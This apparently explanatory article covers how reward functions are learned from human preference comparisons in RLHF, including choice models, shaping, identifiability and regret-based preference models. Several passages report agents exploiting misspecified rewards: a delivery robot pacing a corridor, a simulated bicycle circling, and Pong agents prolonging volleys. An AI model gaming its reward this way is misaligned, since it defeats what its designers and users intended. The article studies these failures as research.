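# Does a reward function learned from human preferences recover the intended objective?

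## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and what it would mean to get it right

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an AI system on people's choices between examples of its behaviour. A person watches two short recordings of the system and picks the one in which it behaves better. A program fits a numerical score to hundreds or thousands of these choices, and the system then learns by trial and error to earn a high score. Engineers use the method when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. The method became a standard stage in training chatbots under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and researchers also apply it to video games and simulated robots.

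The fitted score is the learned reward. It stands in for the target reward, the function that would express what the person wants. Nobody has written the target reward down, and the learning program has no access to it. Whether the learned reward recovers the target is several questions, and telling them apart requires understanding how the learning works.

### States, segments and partial return

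In reinforcement learning, the environment is in some state $s$ at each time step. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and whether it is holding a parcel. The robot takes an action $a$, such as moving forward, and the environment changes to a new state, perhaps with some randomness. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each step, and the sum of these numbers over a run is the return. Often a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return from every state.

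People do not compare whole runs, which may be very long. They compare trajectory segments, short recorded stretches of states and actions $(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_H,a_H)$. The sum of the rewards within a segment is its partial return:

$$R(A)=\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t).$$

To learn $r$ from choices, one needs an assumption about how rewards lead to choices. The usual choice model goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, two statisticians who published it in 1952 as a way to estimate scores from paired comparisons. Applied to segments, it gives the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ as

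$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}.$$

The predicted probability that a person prefers one segment to the other depends only on the difference between their partial returns. When the difference is 0, the probability is 0.5. The segment with the higher partial return is preferred with probability 0.88 when the difference is 2, and 0.98 when it is 4. Elo ratings in chess work in the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

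The program then looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison it computes the cross-entropy loss, $-\log P$ of the choice the person made, and it adjusts the reward function to lower the total. If the model gave that choice a probability of 0.88, the loss is 0.13; if it gave only 0.12, the loss is 2.13. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

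Christiano, Leike and colleagues first combined this model with deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), training agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Riad Akrour and colleagues had used the same basic approach some years earlier, on much smaller problems and with hand-coded features. In the 2017 experiments, people compared clips of one to two seconds and took an average of three to five seconds per pair. On eight robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the tasks' built-in rewards. Results on Atari were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, agents improved at most games but never got past the first level of Qbert. The method could also teach behaviour for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected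 in less than an hour.

The formula implies that a person's error rate falls to zero as the gap between two segments grows. People make some errors, such as misclicks, however large the gap, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a choice was random when fitting the reward. The method has otherwise changed little. Two papers on control tasks, *PrefMoE* (2026) and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), start from the same formula and loss. Reward models for chatbots also use this formula, with a prompt in place of the state and a complete response in place of the action, so a segment is a single step long.

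### The parcel problem

Take two segments of three steps each. In segment $A$ the robot carries a parcel down a corridor, hands it over, and turns away from the door. In segment $B$ it rides a lift and delivers nothing. The person prefers $A$. Here are two reward functions, both of which give 0 to every step of $B$:

| Step of segment $A$ | Reward for the delivery only | Reward spread over the segment |
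|---|---|---|
| Carries the parcel down the corridor | 0 | 2/3 |
| Hands the parcel over | 2 | 2/3 |
| Turns away from the door | 0 | 2/3 |
| Partial return | 2 | 2 |

Both functions give a difference of 2, hence a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, so the label gives no reason to prefer either one. The choice between them still matters a great deal when a policy is trained. Under the spread-out reward, a robot that paces the corridor for thirty steps carrying a parcel collects 20 points, ten times what it would get for one trip that ends in a delivery.

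One might hope that the fitting procedure has some built-in tendency to find the delivery. Calculus says otherwise. Write $d=R(A)-R(B)$ for the difference and $P$ for the probability that the model gives to the person's choice. The loss is $L=-\log P$, and its derivative with respect to $d$ is $-(1-P)$. Each step's reward enters $d$ exactly once, with a coefficient of $+1$ if the step belongs to $A$ and $-1$ if it belongs to $B$. So for every step $t$ of the preferred segment,

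$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_t}=-(1-P),$$

and for every step of the other segment the derivative is $+(1-P)$. No $t$ appears on the right-hand side. The push on the handover is exactly as strong as the push on the walk down the corridor.

Suppose the program stores one number per step in a table and starts from zeros. Gradient descent raises all three entries for $A$ together and lowers all three for $B$ together. When the difference reaches 2, each step of $A$ stands at $1/3$ and each step of $B$ at $-1/3$, a third reward function that fits the label as well as the two in the table above. (It does not stop there, since with a single label a wider gap always means a lower loss.)

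The factor $1-P$ scales the update from a whole comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast prediction models, notes that the update shrinks as the model becomes confident in the recorded choice, so training concentrates on pairs whose scores are still close. However, the factor is even larger for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. It is the same for every step in a segment, so it doesn't affect how credit is divided among the steps.

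A neural network's outputs share parameters, so equal pushes on three outputs may move them by different amounts, more for one kind of step than for another. Any such difference would come from the network's architecture, its starting point and the other data, not from any information in this label about what the person was looking at.

More comparisons can help if they isolate what the person cares about. Let segment $C$ be the same as $A$ except that the robot stands at the door and keeps hold of the parcel, and suppose the person prefers $A$ to $C$. The corridor and the turn away now occur in both segments, so the pushes on their rewards cancel and only the handover's reward goes up. The two rewards in the table also no longer fit equally well. If both assign 0 to standing at the door, the delivery-only reward still gives the person's choice a probability of 0.88, while the spread-out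 reward gives it 0.66.

This is the credit assignment problem of deciding how much each step contributed to a judgement of the whole segment. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that a large enough set of comparisons would settle it, but that with too few, the choice among the rewards that fit becomes arbitrary. They say the typical failure is a reward that gives each segment the right total but distributes it wrongly within the segment. What counts as large enough must depend on which contrasts the data contain, since even a million comparisons of corridor deliveries with lift rides would not help solve the parcel problem.

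The plain sum assumes that people weigh every step equally when they compare behaviors. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) and *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replace it with a weighted sum, in which each step's reward has its own weight.

### Changes to a reward that make no difference

Many different reward functions have the same optimal policies, and any of them will do for someone who only wants a good policy. Requiring the learned reward to equal the target exactly would therefore be too strict.

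Multiplication by a positive constant is the simplest case. Twice the reward means twice the return for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays as it was. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a less obvious case in 1999. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* they proved that one can add to each step the term

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state. This is potential-based shaping. The potential works like altitude on a walk. Each step earns a bonus for going up and pays for going down, and along any route the bonuses cancel except at the two ends:

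$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero where the task ends, or if discounting shrinks the first term to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on where the agent started. The value of every action available in a state therefore changes by the same amount, so the best action stays the same.

Bonuses without this structure can stop an agent from completing its task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture by Klassen (2016) on the 1999 paper, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, someone adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so each forward-and-back loop gains 1 point. With no discounting, the bicycle scores more by looping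 forever than by reaching the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported similar behaviour in 1998. Their simulated bicycle, rewarded for driving towards the goal but not punished for driving away, went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point. In Klassen's example, a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal removes the incentive to loop, because a step back then loses 4 points and the loop loses 2, as it did without the bonus.

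Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change other than these may change the optimal policy. When the environment is fixed and known, more changes are allowed. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that these are exactly the changes that preserve the set of best actions in each state.

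Unlike rescaling, adding the same constant to the reward for every step often changes which policy is best. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use a small grid world in which each step earns −1 point until the agent reaches a goal and the episode ends. The best policy is to take the shortest path to the goal. If 2 is added to the reward for every step, each step earns 1 point and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. In a task where all runs have the same length, the constant would not matter because it would change every run's total by the same amount.

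These changes affect comparisons in almost the opposite way. Adding a constant to every step does not change the choice probabilities for two segments of equal length, because the constant cancels out of the difference between them, but it may reverse the best policy. Doubling the reward leaves the best policy unchanged but raises the predicted probability for the parcel pair from 0.88 to 0.98. Choice data from such segments therefore carry information about scale, which does not affect the best policy, but none about the constant, which sometimes does. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem incidentally when they removed early endings from all their tasks, which they did because the moment an episode ends gives away information about the goal. With fixed episode lengths, adding a constant does not change the best policy.

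Comparing two reward functions directly requires ignoring differences that don't affect which policy is optimal. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance, EPIC, that converts each function to a standard form without potential-based shaping, then measures the correlation between the two, which ignores scale. Equivalent rewards therefore have distance zero. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that the values a function assigns to transitions that can never occur are often arbitrary and can distort the comparison.

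### Four senses of "well specified"

Kim and colleagues report that their model can "induce a well-specified reward". Verma and Metcalf call a reward "well-aligned" if a policy that learns from it is optimal under the target reward. Claims that a learned reward is right can mean at least four things.

- The choice model is true of people. They really do choose with the probabilities that the formula yields for the target reward.
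- The reward is identifiable. Unlimited data from the assumed choice model would determine it, up to differences that leave the best policies alone.
- The learned reward predicts new preferences, on pairs that were not in the training data.
- A policy trained on the learned reward does well under the target reward.

It is natural to expect these to stand or fall together. They don't, and small cases are enough to separate them.

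Even if the choice model is exactly true, the reward may not be identifiable. In the grid world, people could choose exactly as Bradley and Terry's formula prescribes, and no number of comparisons between equal-length segments would show whether a step loses a point or earns one. Skalse and colleagues reach a much more favourable result for the same choice model because they allow comparisons between segments of different lengths, even between a single step and an empty segment, and the constant no longer cancels in those comparisons.

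Identifiability concerns what could be learned from unlimited data. In the parcel example, a rich enough set of comparisons would distinguish the handover from the corridor. But the one label in that example doesn't determine which reward is right, so a program trained on it may learn a bad policy even if the reward is identifiable.

A learned reward may predict only which segment people will prefer, or it may also be calibrated, meaning that people choose the favoured segment in about 88 of every 100 pairs to which the model gives 0.88. *From Approximation to Emergence* rightly treats accuracy on held-out pairs, calibration and the behaviour of the resulting policy as separate tests. If every new pair again compares a corridor delivery with a lift ride, the spread-out reward passes the tests of accuracy and calibration, but its policy paces the corridor. Held-out pairs usually come from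 the same pool of behaviour as the training pairs, whereas maximising the reward favours behaviour outside that pool whenever it scores higher.

In one variant of their Pong experiment, Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the beginning of training, and the learned reward captured only part of the game's true reward. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy changes, as in their main method.

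A reward that predicts preferences badly can also produce a good policy. Suppose the target reward is 2 for a handover and 0 for everything else, without discounting. In one segment, the robot stands on the doorstep throughout and hands over a parcel. In another, it carries a parcel from the depot to the doorstep and keeps it. Under the target reward, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first segment is 0.88. Now add to each step's reward the change in a potential that is 5 at the doorstep and 0 at the depot and at the end of the task. The first segment begins and ends in the same place, so its partial return is still 2, but the second segment's return rises from 0 to 5, and the predicted probability that a person prefers the first drops to 0.05. Someone who tested this reward on held-out comparisons would reject it, even though its optimal policies are the same as the target's.

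How well a policy does depends on more than the reward. Training algorithms do not always find the optimum, and some rewards are easier to learn from than others. Christiano and colleagues used 1,400 artificial comparisons, which a program generated from the robot tasks' true rewards, and got slightly better policies than by training on the true rewards directly. They suggest that the learned reward was better shaped because it gave credit for behaviour that usually precedes success. Spreading credit this way causes trouble in the corridor, but it seems to have helped here. Success also depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues show that even unlimited comparisons do not determine the reward for transitions that are impossible in the environment the data come from. A reward that works perfectly in a simulator may therefore be arbitrary in an environment where those transitions can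 happen.

When the choice model is false, the learned reward depends partly on which pairs people are asked to compare. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the standard fit then yields the Bradley-Terry model closest to people's actual choice probabilities, with closeness averaged over pairs in proportion to how often each pair occurs in the data. For example, people might choose $X$ over $Y$, $Y$ over $Z$, and $Z$ over $X$, each with probability 0.7, which no set of scores can fit. If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted scores are equal and the model predicts a probability of 0.5 for every choice. If the data contain no comparison of $Z$ with $X$, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly but predicts that people will choose $X$ over $Z$ with probability 0.84, when they actually choose $Z$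 with probability 0.7.

Yet a false choice model need not lead to a bad policy. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) considers people who judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones, while the program assumes that they judge by partial return. The program then recovers a function that gives 0 to the best action in each state and a negative number to every other action. This function badly misrepresents what the person values, since a delivery earns 0, the same as any correct step on the way to it. But no run can total more than 0, and only a run made up entirely of best actions reaches 0, so the optimal policies are exactly those of the target reward. The proof holds for the exact function, but an estimate from finite data may give the best action in some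 state slightly more or less than 0. The damage from such errors depends on the highest total available on any loop that returns to its starting state. If that total is positive, the agent can keep gaining reward by repeating the loop.

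## The view that comparisons suffice if the model of human choice is right

Knox and colleagues argue that people normally judge a segment by its regret, and that most preference-based reinforcement learning misinterprets their choices. On this view, the comparisons contain enough information to recover what people want. The error comes from the rule that programs use to interpret them, and a better model of human choice would correct it.

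### Regret and the optimal advantage

Regret rests on two standard quantities. The value $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected return that an agent can get from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest expected return if it takes action $a$ first. The difference between them,

$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s),$$

is the optimal advantage of the action. Despite the name it is never positive. It is 0 for a best action, and for any other action it is negative by the amount of return that the agent loses by taking it. The regret of a segment $\sigma$ is the total loss over its steps:

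$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\bigl[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\bigr]=-\sum_{t=1}^{H}A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

The regret model keeps the logistic formula and replaces partial return with negative regret:

$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma_2)-\text{regret}(\sigma_1))}}.$$

If each action always has the same result in a given state and there is no discounting, the values of the intermediate states cancel. Regret is then the value of the segment's first state, minus the partial return, minus the value of its last state. It therefore depends on where the segment starts and ends as well as on the partial return.

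In the grid world where each step earns −1 point until the agent reaches the goal, consider two segments that both start five steps from the goal. The agent takes two steps toward the goal in one segment and two steps away from it in the other.

| Segment | Value at the start | Partial return | Value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps toward the goal | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from the goal | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |

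The regret model predicts that a person prefers the first segment with probability 0.98. The partial-return model predicts 0.5, which is implausible for anyone who knows where the goal is. The same problem arises in chess, where all the reward comes at the end, so any two segments from the middle of a game have the same partial return. The two models agree when both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. They differ on fragments, which are what people usually compare.

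In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, a car is moving fast near a brick wall. In one segment, the car starts out safe and heads for the wall, and the recording stops just before the impact. In the other, the car starts on course for a crash and escapes with a scrape. Partial return favours the first segment, because the car has not lost any points yet. Suppose that a crash loses 100 points and a scrape loses 1, and that it is too late to brake when the first recording stops. In the first segment, the car goes from a state worth 0 to a state worth −100 without losing any points, so the regret is 100. In the second, the car starts in a state worth −1, because a scrape is the best result still available. It loses that point and ends safe, so the regret is 0.

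If the first recording ran for one more second, the car would hit the wall and lose 100 points. Taken as its own segment, that second would have a regret of 0, because no action in it could have prevented the crash. The regret comes from the earlier steering that made the crash unavoidable.

Luck has no effect, for a similar reason. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but $Q^*$ averages over all the draws that might have followed, so buying the ticket still counts as a mistake.

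### The identifiability theorem

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. If every pair of segments of some fixed length appears infinitely often in the data, with labels that follow the regret model under the target reward, then any combination of reward and discount factor that minimises the loss on these data has exactly the same optimal policies as the target. The theorem does not require the logistic formula, only that people choose the segment with less regret more than half the time and split evenly when the regrets are equal.

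The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Regret is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when every action in the segment is a best action.
2. The segments with zero regret are therefore the ones that no other segment beats more than half the time. The labels alone are enough to pick them out.
3. Every best action occurs in at least one of these segments, because an agent can take it and then carry on optimally. No other action occurs in any of them. Together they give a complete list of the best actions in each state.
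4. This list determines the optimal policies, which are the policies that only take actions on the list.
5. A reward that minimises the loss reproduces the choice probabilities. It therefore gives the same top segments, the same list and the same optimal policies.

The argument depends mostly on its first step. Regret has a minimum, and a segment that reaches it contains only optimal actions, wherever it started. The highest partial return doesn't show this, because a segment may achieve it just through luck or by starting next to the goal.

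### Three cases where partial return fails

The partial-return model fails the same test if people never make errors. Suppose an agent can play safe for 0 points or take a gamble that wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 points on average, so it is the best action. If the win were only 9 points, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and playing safe would be best. But a person who always picks the higher partial return ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss in both cases, so the labels are identical. The labels differ if the person compares regret instead, because they prefer both outcomes of the gamble to playing safe when the win is 11 points, and playing safe to both when it is 9.

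Human error would help identify the payoff here. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people would choose the safe result over the win about 12 times in 100,000 if the win paid 9, and about 2 times in 100,000 if it paid 11. With unlimited data, this difference would reveal the payoff. In practice nobody collects enough labels to detect it, though it would be easier to detect with smaller rewards, where errors are more common.

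The failure can occur without chance. Suppose an agent can leave a room directly and lose 10 points, or take a two-step detour and lose 4 points on each step. With one-step segments and error-free labels, the data show only that a detour step is better than the direct exit. The data would be the same if the agent lost 6 points on each detour step, but the detour would then lose 12 points in total and the direct exit would be best.

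Variable-length episodes are a problem for partial return with or without errors, because adding a constant to each step's reward can change the objective from reaching the goal to avoiding it. The constant changes the preferences predicted from regret but not those predicted from partial return. Suppose each step in the grid world earns +1 instead of −1, with a discount factor just below 1 to keep returns finite. Any action that doesn't end the episode is then optimal, so both segments in the table have zero regret, and the predicted probability falls from 0.98 to 0.5. Knox and colleagues write that this limitation of partial return "has arisen dramatically" in their own experiments.

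If people choose by partial return, their comparisons of one-step segments contain no information about the discount factor, because the partial return of a single step is its immediate reward whatever the factor is. But the best policy may depend on the discount factor. An agent that can have 1 point now or 3 points two steps later should take the 1 point if the factor is 0.5, since the 3 points are then worth only 0.75. If the factor is 0.9, they are worth 2.43, and it should wait. Regret depends on the discount factor even for one step, because $V^*$ and $Q^*$ do. This limitation of partial return probably matters least for control tasks, where engineers usually set the discount factor themselves. It matters more for chatbots, whose reward models use one-step segments.

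### What people chose in the delivery game

None of this shows that people choose by regret. To find out whether they do, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van loses 1 point per move on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Each coin adds a point and each roadblock subtracts one. A run ends when the van reaches its destination, which adds 50 points, or hits a sheep, which subtracts 50. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, learned these values as sums of money and drove the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

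Because the participants had learned the target reward, the researchers could calculate the partial return and regret of every segment and test which better predicted the choices. The average loss on held-out choices was 0.69 for a model that always predicts 0.5, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. Regret predicted the choices better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. A loss of 0.62 is equivalent to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 0.54, and a loss of 0.57 is equivalent to a probability of about 0.57.

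A more direct test used pairs with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. So people seem to care where a segment starts and ends, which partial return ignores.

The researchers then fitted rewards to the choices and computed the best policy for each. They counted a policy as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where an optimal policy scores 1 and a random one scores 0. With roughly 180 preferences or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, although the regret model's policies nearly always scored slightly higher. With 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often.

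Without a second batch of pairs, which the researchers had collected solely to help it, the partial-return model did worse than a random policy. Its performance with that batch therefore doesn't show that the choice model stops mattering once there are enough data.

The regret model also did better on artificial labels. In 100 random variants of the game, each model learned from labels generated by its own formula, and the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often at every dataset size. So even if people followed the partial-return formula perfectly, their choices would be less informative than if they followed the regret formula. But all of these tests used small grids and rewards that were weighted sums of a few known features.

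### An advantage function mistaken for a reward

If people choose by regret, standard programs have been learning the optimal advantage rather than a reward, as Knox and colleagues showed in their 2023 follow-up. Both choice models add up one number per step and put the difference between two totals through the logistic function. The program fits that number and treats it as a reward, but when the labels come from regret, the number it learns is the optimal advantage. In the grid world, the program would learn 0 for each step toward the goal and −2 for each step away, although the target reward is −1 for both.

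This mistake often does little harm, and potential-based shaping explains why. If the potential of each state is its value $V^*$, the shaped reward for a step is

$$r(s,a)+\gamma V^*(s')-V^*(s),$$

and its expected value is exactly $A^*(s,a)$. The optimal advantage is thus the target reward plus a bonus that leaves the optimal policies alone. It is also an unusually helpful bonus, because the agent finds out at once how much each action costs in the long run. In the follow-up's experiments, a standard trial-and-error algorithm called Q-learning learned faster from the advantage function than from the target reward. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be why methods based on partial return work so well in practice despite describing people poorly.

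Trial and error is unnecessary here, since the best action in any state is the one with the highest advantage. Picking that action also avoids the problem of loops with a positive total, which can keep a trained policy going forever. A trained policy can also have the opposite bias. The undetermined constant may push a state's highest fitted advantage below 0 as easily as above it, and if every loop has a negative total, the policy learns to end the episode even when it should continue.

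These biases hurt performance only when they go against the task. In a preprint of the follow-up, Knox and colleagues compared training a policy on the fitted function with picking the highest-scoring action. They found a difference in performance in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the difference was in the direction expected from the bias. In the other two, both methods were near-optimal.

A partial remedy is to let segments continue past the end of an episode, with the reward fixed at 0 for every step after it. Suppose one segment reaches the goal after two steps and then has one empty step, while the other has three ordinary steps. A constant $c$ added to the ordinary rewards now adds $2c$ to one total and $3c$ to the other, so it no longer cancels. In the experiments, this moved the highest fitted advantages closer to 0 and improved the policies a great deal, but it didn't remove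 all of the bias. Knox and colleagues warn against concluding that the partial-return model is safe to trust.

They also reinterpret chatbot training. Developers usually treat each reply as a complete task, which amounts to a discount factor of 0, even though conversations have many turns. If raters judge by regret, the fitted function is an advantage function, and choosing the reply with the highest advantage is right for the whole conversation under any discount factor. This justification is tidier, but the procedure is the same, so the success of chatbots isn't evidence for either choice model.

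### Training people to fit the model

Researchers can also try to influence people to choose as the model assumes, rather than change the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed some participants each segment's partial return or regret, trained others to work it out themselves, and changed only the question for the rest. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

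The table gives the percentage of choices in which the person chose the segment with the higher partial return or the lower regret, depending on the model. The "steered" columns cover people whom the researchers had pushed toward that model.

| Intervention | Partial return, control | Partial return, steered | Regret, control | Regret, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 48.6 | 75.3 | 55.9 | 75.8 |
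| Training in the same game | 53.7 | 75.5 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Training, then a different game | 60.0 | 86.3 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Changing only the question | 54.8 | 65.2 | 69.9 | 68.7 |

In all four control groups, regret matched people's choices better than partial return did, which supports the original finding with new participants. The researchers could always steer people toward partial return, even by changing only a few words, but could steer them toward regret only when people saw the regret value or had trained in the same game.

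Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people. On a seven-point scale for difficulty staying focused, the regret group in the two-game experiment averaged 2.4 and the partial-return group 1.2. Yet the regret group agreed more with the rule they had learned, at 6.6 out of 7 compared with 4.8. Perhaps people already judge roughly by regret, and making them calculate it interferes with their judgment.

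Training people to follow partial return in the delivery game made the partial-return model a much better description of their choices, but the rewards fitted with that model led to near-optimal policies less often than those learned from the control group's choices. The likely reason is the undetermined constant. The dataset had too few pairs in which one segment reaches the destination early, and adding 50 such pairs with artificial labels improved the results. So getting the choice model right isn't enough if the model isn't identifiable from the pairs that people see.

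The numbers warrant some caution, partly because each group outside the first row had only nine or ten people. In the same-game training experiment, the researchers excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Uneven exclusions can make groups differ for reasons other than the training. Participants in every experiment also learned the target reward beforehand, whereas in real use nobody can state it.

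### What the judge must know, and what it costs to compute

The regret model assumes that people know roughly what the best action would have achieved, since they need this to recognize a mistake. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption becomes less realistic as the judge's expertise falls. They deliberately made the delivery game hard to play optimally, and the regret model still described people's preferences better. But a ten-by-ten grid is easier to judge than a long conversation or a large piece of software.

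If a judge is mistaken about the environment, a program can learn the mistake as a preference. Suppose a robot takes a shortcut that the judge doesn't know about, and the judge thinks it is wandering off and prefers the longer route. A program that assumes the judge knows the environment can explain this label only through the reward, for example by penalizing the shortcut's floor. Details that judges miss in a recording can mislead a program in a similar way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention a related model by Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy that drops the assumption that people value a state by what an optimal policy would achieve from it.

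Regret also takes more computation than partial return. Partial return is a sum, while regret depends on the optimal policy for the current estimate of the reward function. That estimate changes with every update, so in principle the program must solve the whole task again each time. Knox and colleagues instead prepare a set of policies in advance and record how much of each reward feature each policy collects. They can then quickly calculate every policy's value for any new set of feature weights, and the best of these policies approximates the optimal one. This works for the six features of the delivery game, but for a large neural network it is much less clear which policies to prepare or what the features would be. Joey Hejna and colleagues avoid the problem with contrastive preference learning, which uses the regret model to learn a policy directly, without learning a reward function.

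### How much error can the choice model contain?

Regret may be a better model of human choice than partial return, but surely no one's choices fit it exactly. Whether that matters depends on how much a small error in the choice model distorts the learned reward. The most thorough analysis of this, Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), addresses the related problem of inferring a reward from demonstrations, where a person performs the task instead of comparing recordings.

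They find that the ambiguity left by the data is harmless as long as the learned reward is used in the environment where it was learned, but that nothing guarantees good behaviour in a new one. The standard models of behaviour tolerate some kinds of error, but even a mild error in the assumed discount factor, or in the assumed effects of actions, can cause very large errors in the reward.

Shaping gives a sense of how a small error can become so large. Suppose the person's discount factor is $\gamma$ and the program assumes $\hat\gamma$. The program can add $\hat\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to its reward for any potential $\Phi$ without changing how well it fits. Under the true discount factor, this addition is

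$$\hat\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\bigr]+(\hat\gamma-\gamma)\,\Phi(s').$$

The part in square brackets is harmless shaping. The remainder is a real change to the reward, and it can be arbitrarily large because $\Phi$ can be. The fitted reward still gives the right best actions if the engineer trains the policy in the same environment and with the same wrong discount factor $\hat\gamma$, but it fails under other conditions.

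Skalse and Abate's theorems do not cover comparisons between segments, and they have no direct bearing on partial return. However, the regret model is closely related to one of the models they study. For two one-step segments that start in the same state, the difference in regret is the difference in $Q^*$ between the two actions. The regret model then gives the same probabilities as a "Boltzmann-rational" demonstrator choosing between those two actions, where the probability of each action grows exponentially with its $Q^*$. Regret comparisons therefore probably have the same sensitivity to the discount factor.

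Even if the choice model is learned from data along with the reward, some assumptions about how people choose have to come from elsewhere. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), whose result Skalse and Abate discuss, showed that if a program learns the reward and the model of behaviour together from a single stream of behaviour, and favours explanations that are simple overall, there will always be degenerate solutions that fit the data but get the reward wrong. Improving the assumptions is still useful. In experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), also cited by Skalse and Abate, large errors in the inferred reward shrank as the model of behaviour became more accurate.

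## The view that a model should learn which moments decided the judgement

The regret model changes the number that the choice model adds up over a segment. Kim and colleagues object instead to weighting every step equally. They think a person who watches a robot for three seconds judges it largely by a few moments, such as a fall, and that a program can learn from the labels which moments these were. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents both ideas as attempts to bring the choice model closer to how people judge.

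Regret also singles out moments, though only bad ones, because when a segment contains one serious mistake, nearly all of its regret falls on that step. Kim and colleagues suggest combining their model with regret but do not try it.

### Judging by moments

The psychological support comes mainly from Daniel Kahneman, who argued that people remember an experience by a few of its moments rather than by its total. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes one of his experiments. People held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. Later they did the same again, then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most of them still found painful, though less so. When they chose which of the two to repeat, most picked the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

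If each ten seconds at 14°C has a reward of −2 and each ten seconds of the warmer stretch has a reward of −1, the short trial totals −12 and the long one −15, so partial return favours the short trial. The average per ten seconds favours the long trial, at −1.67 against −2. So does the mean of the worst and last moments, at −1.5 against −2. People's preference for the long trial therefore counts against partial return, but it doesn't distinguish averaging from judging by the worst and last moments.

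Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman tested the role of single moments more directly in 1993, using short, plotless film clips. Viewers moved a slider to show how good or bad they felt at each moment, then rated the whole clip. According to *From Experience to Memory*, the most extreme moment and the final moment together best predicted the overall rating. Psychologists call this the peak-end rule. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* reports that overall ratings were similar in sessions without the slider, so the slider doesn't seem to have created the effect.

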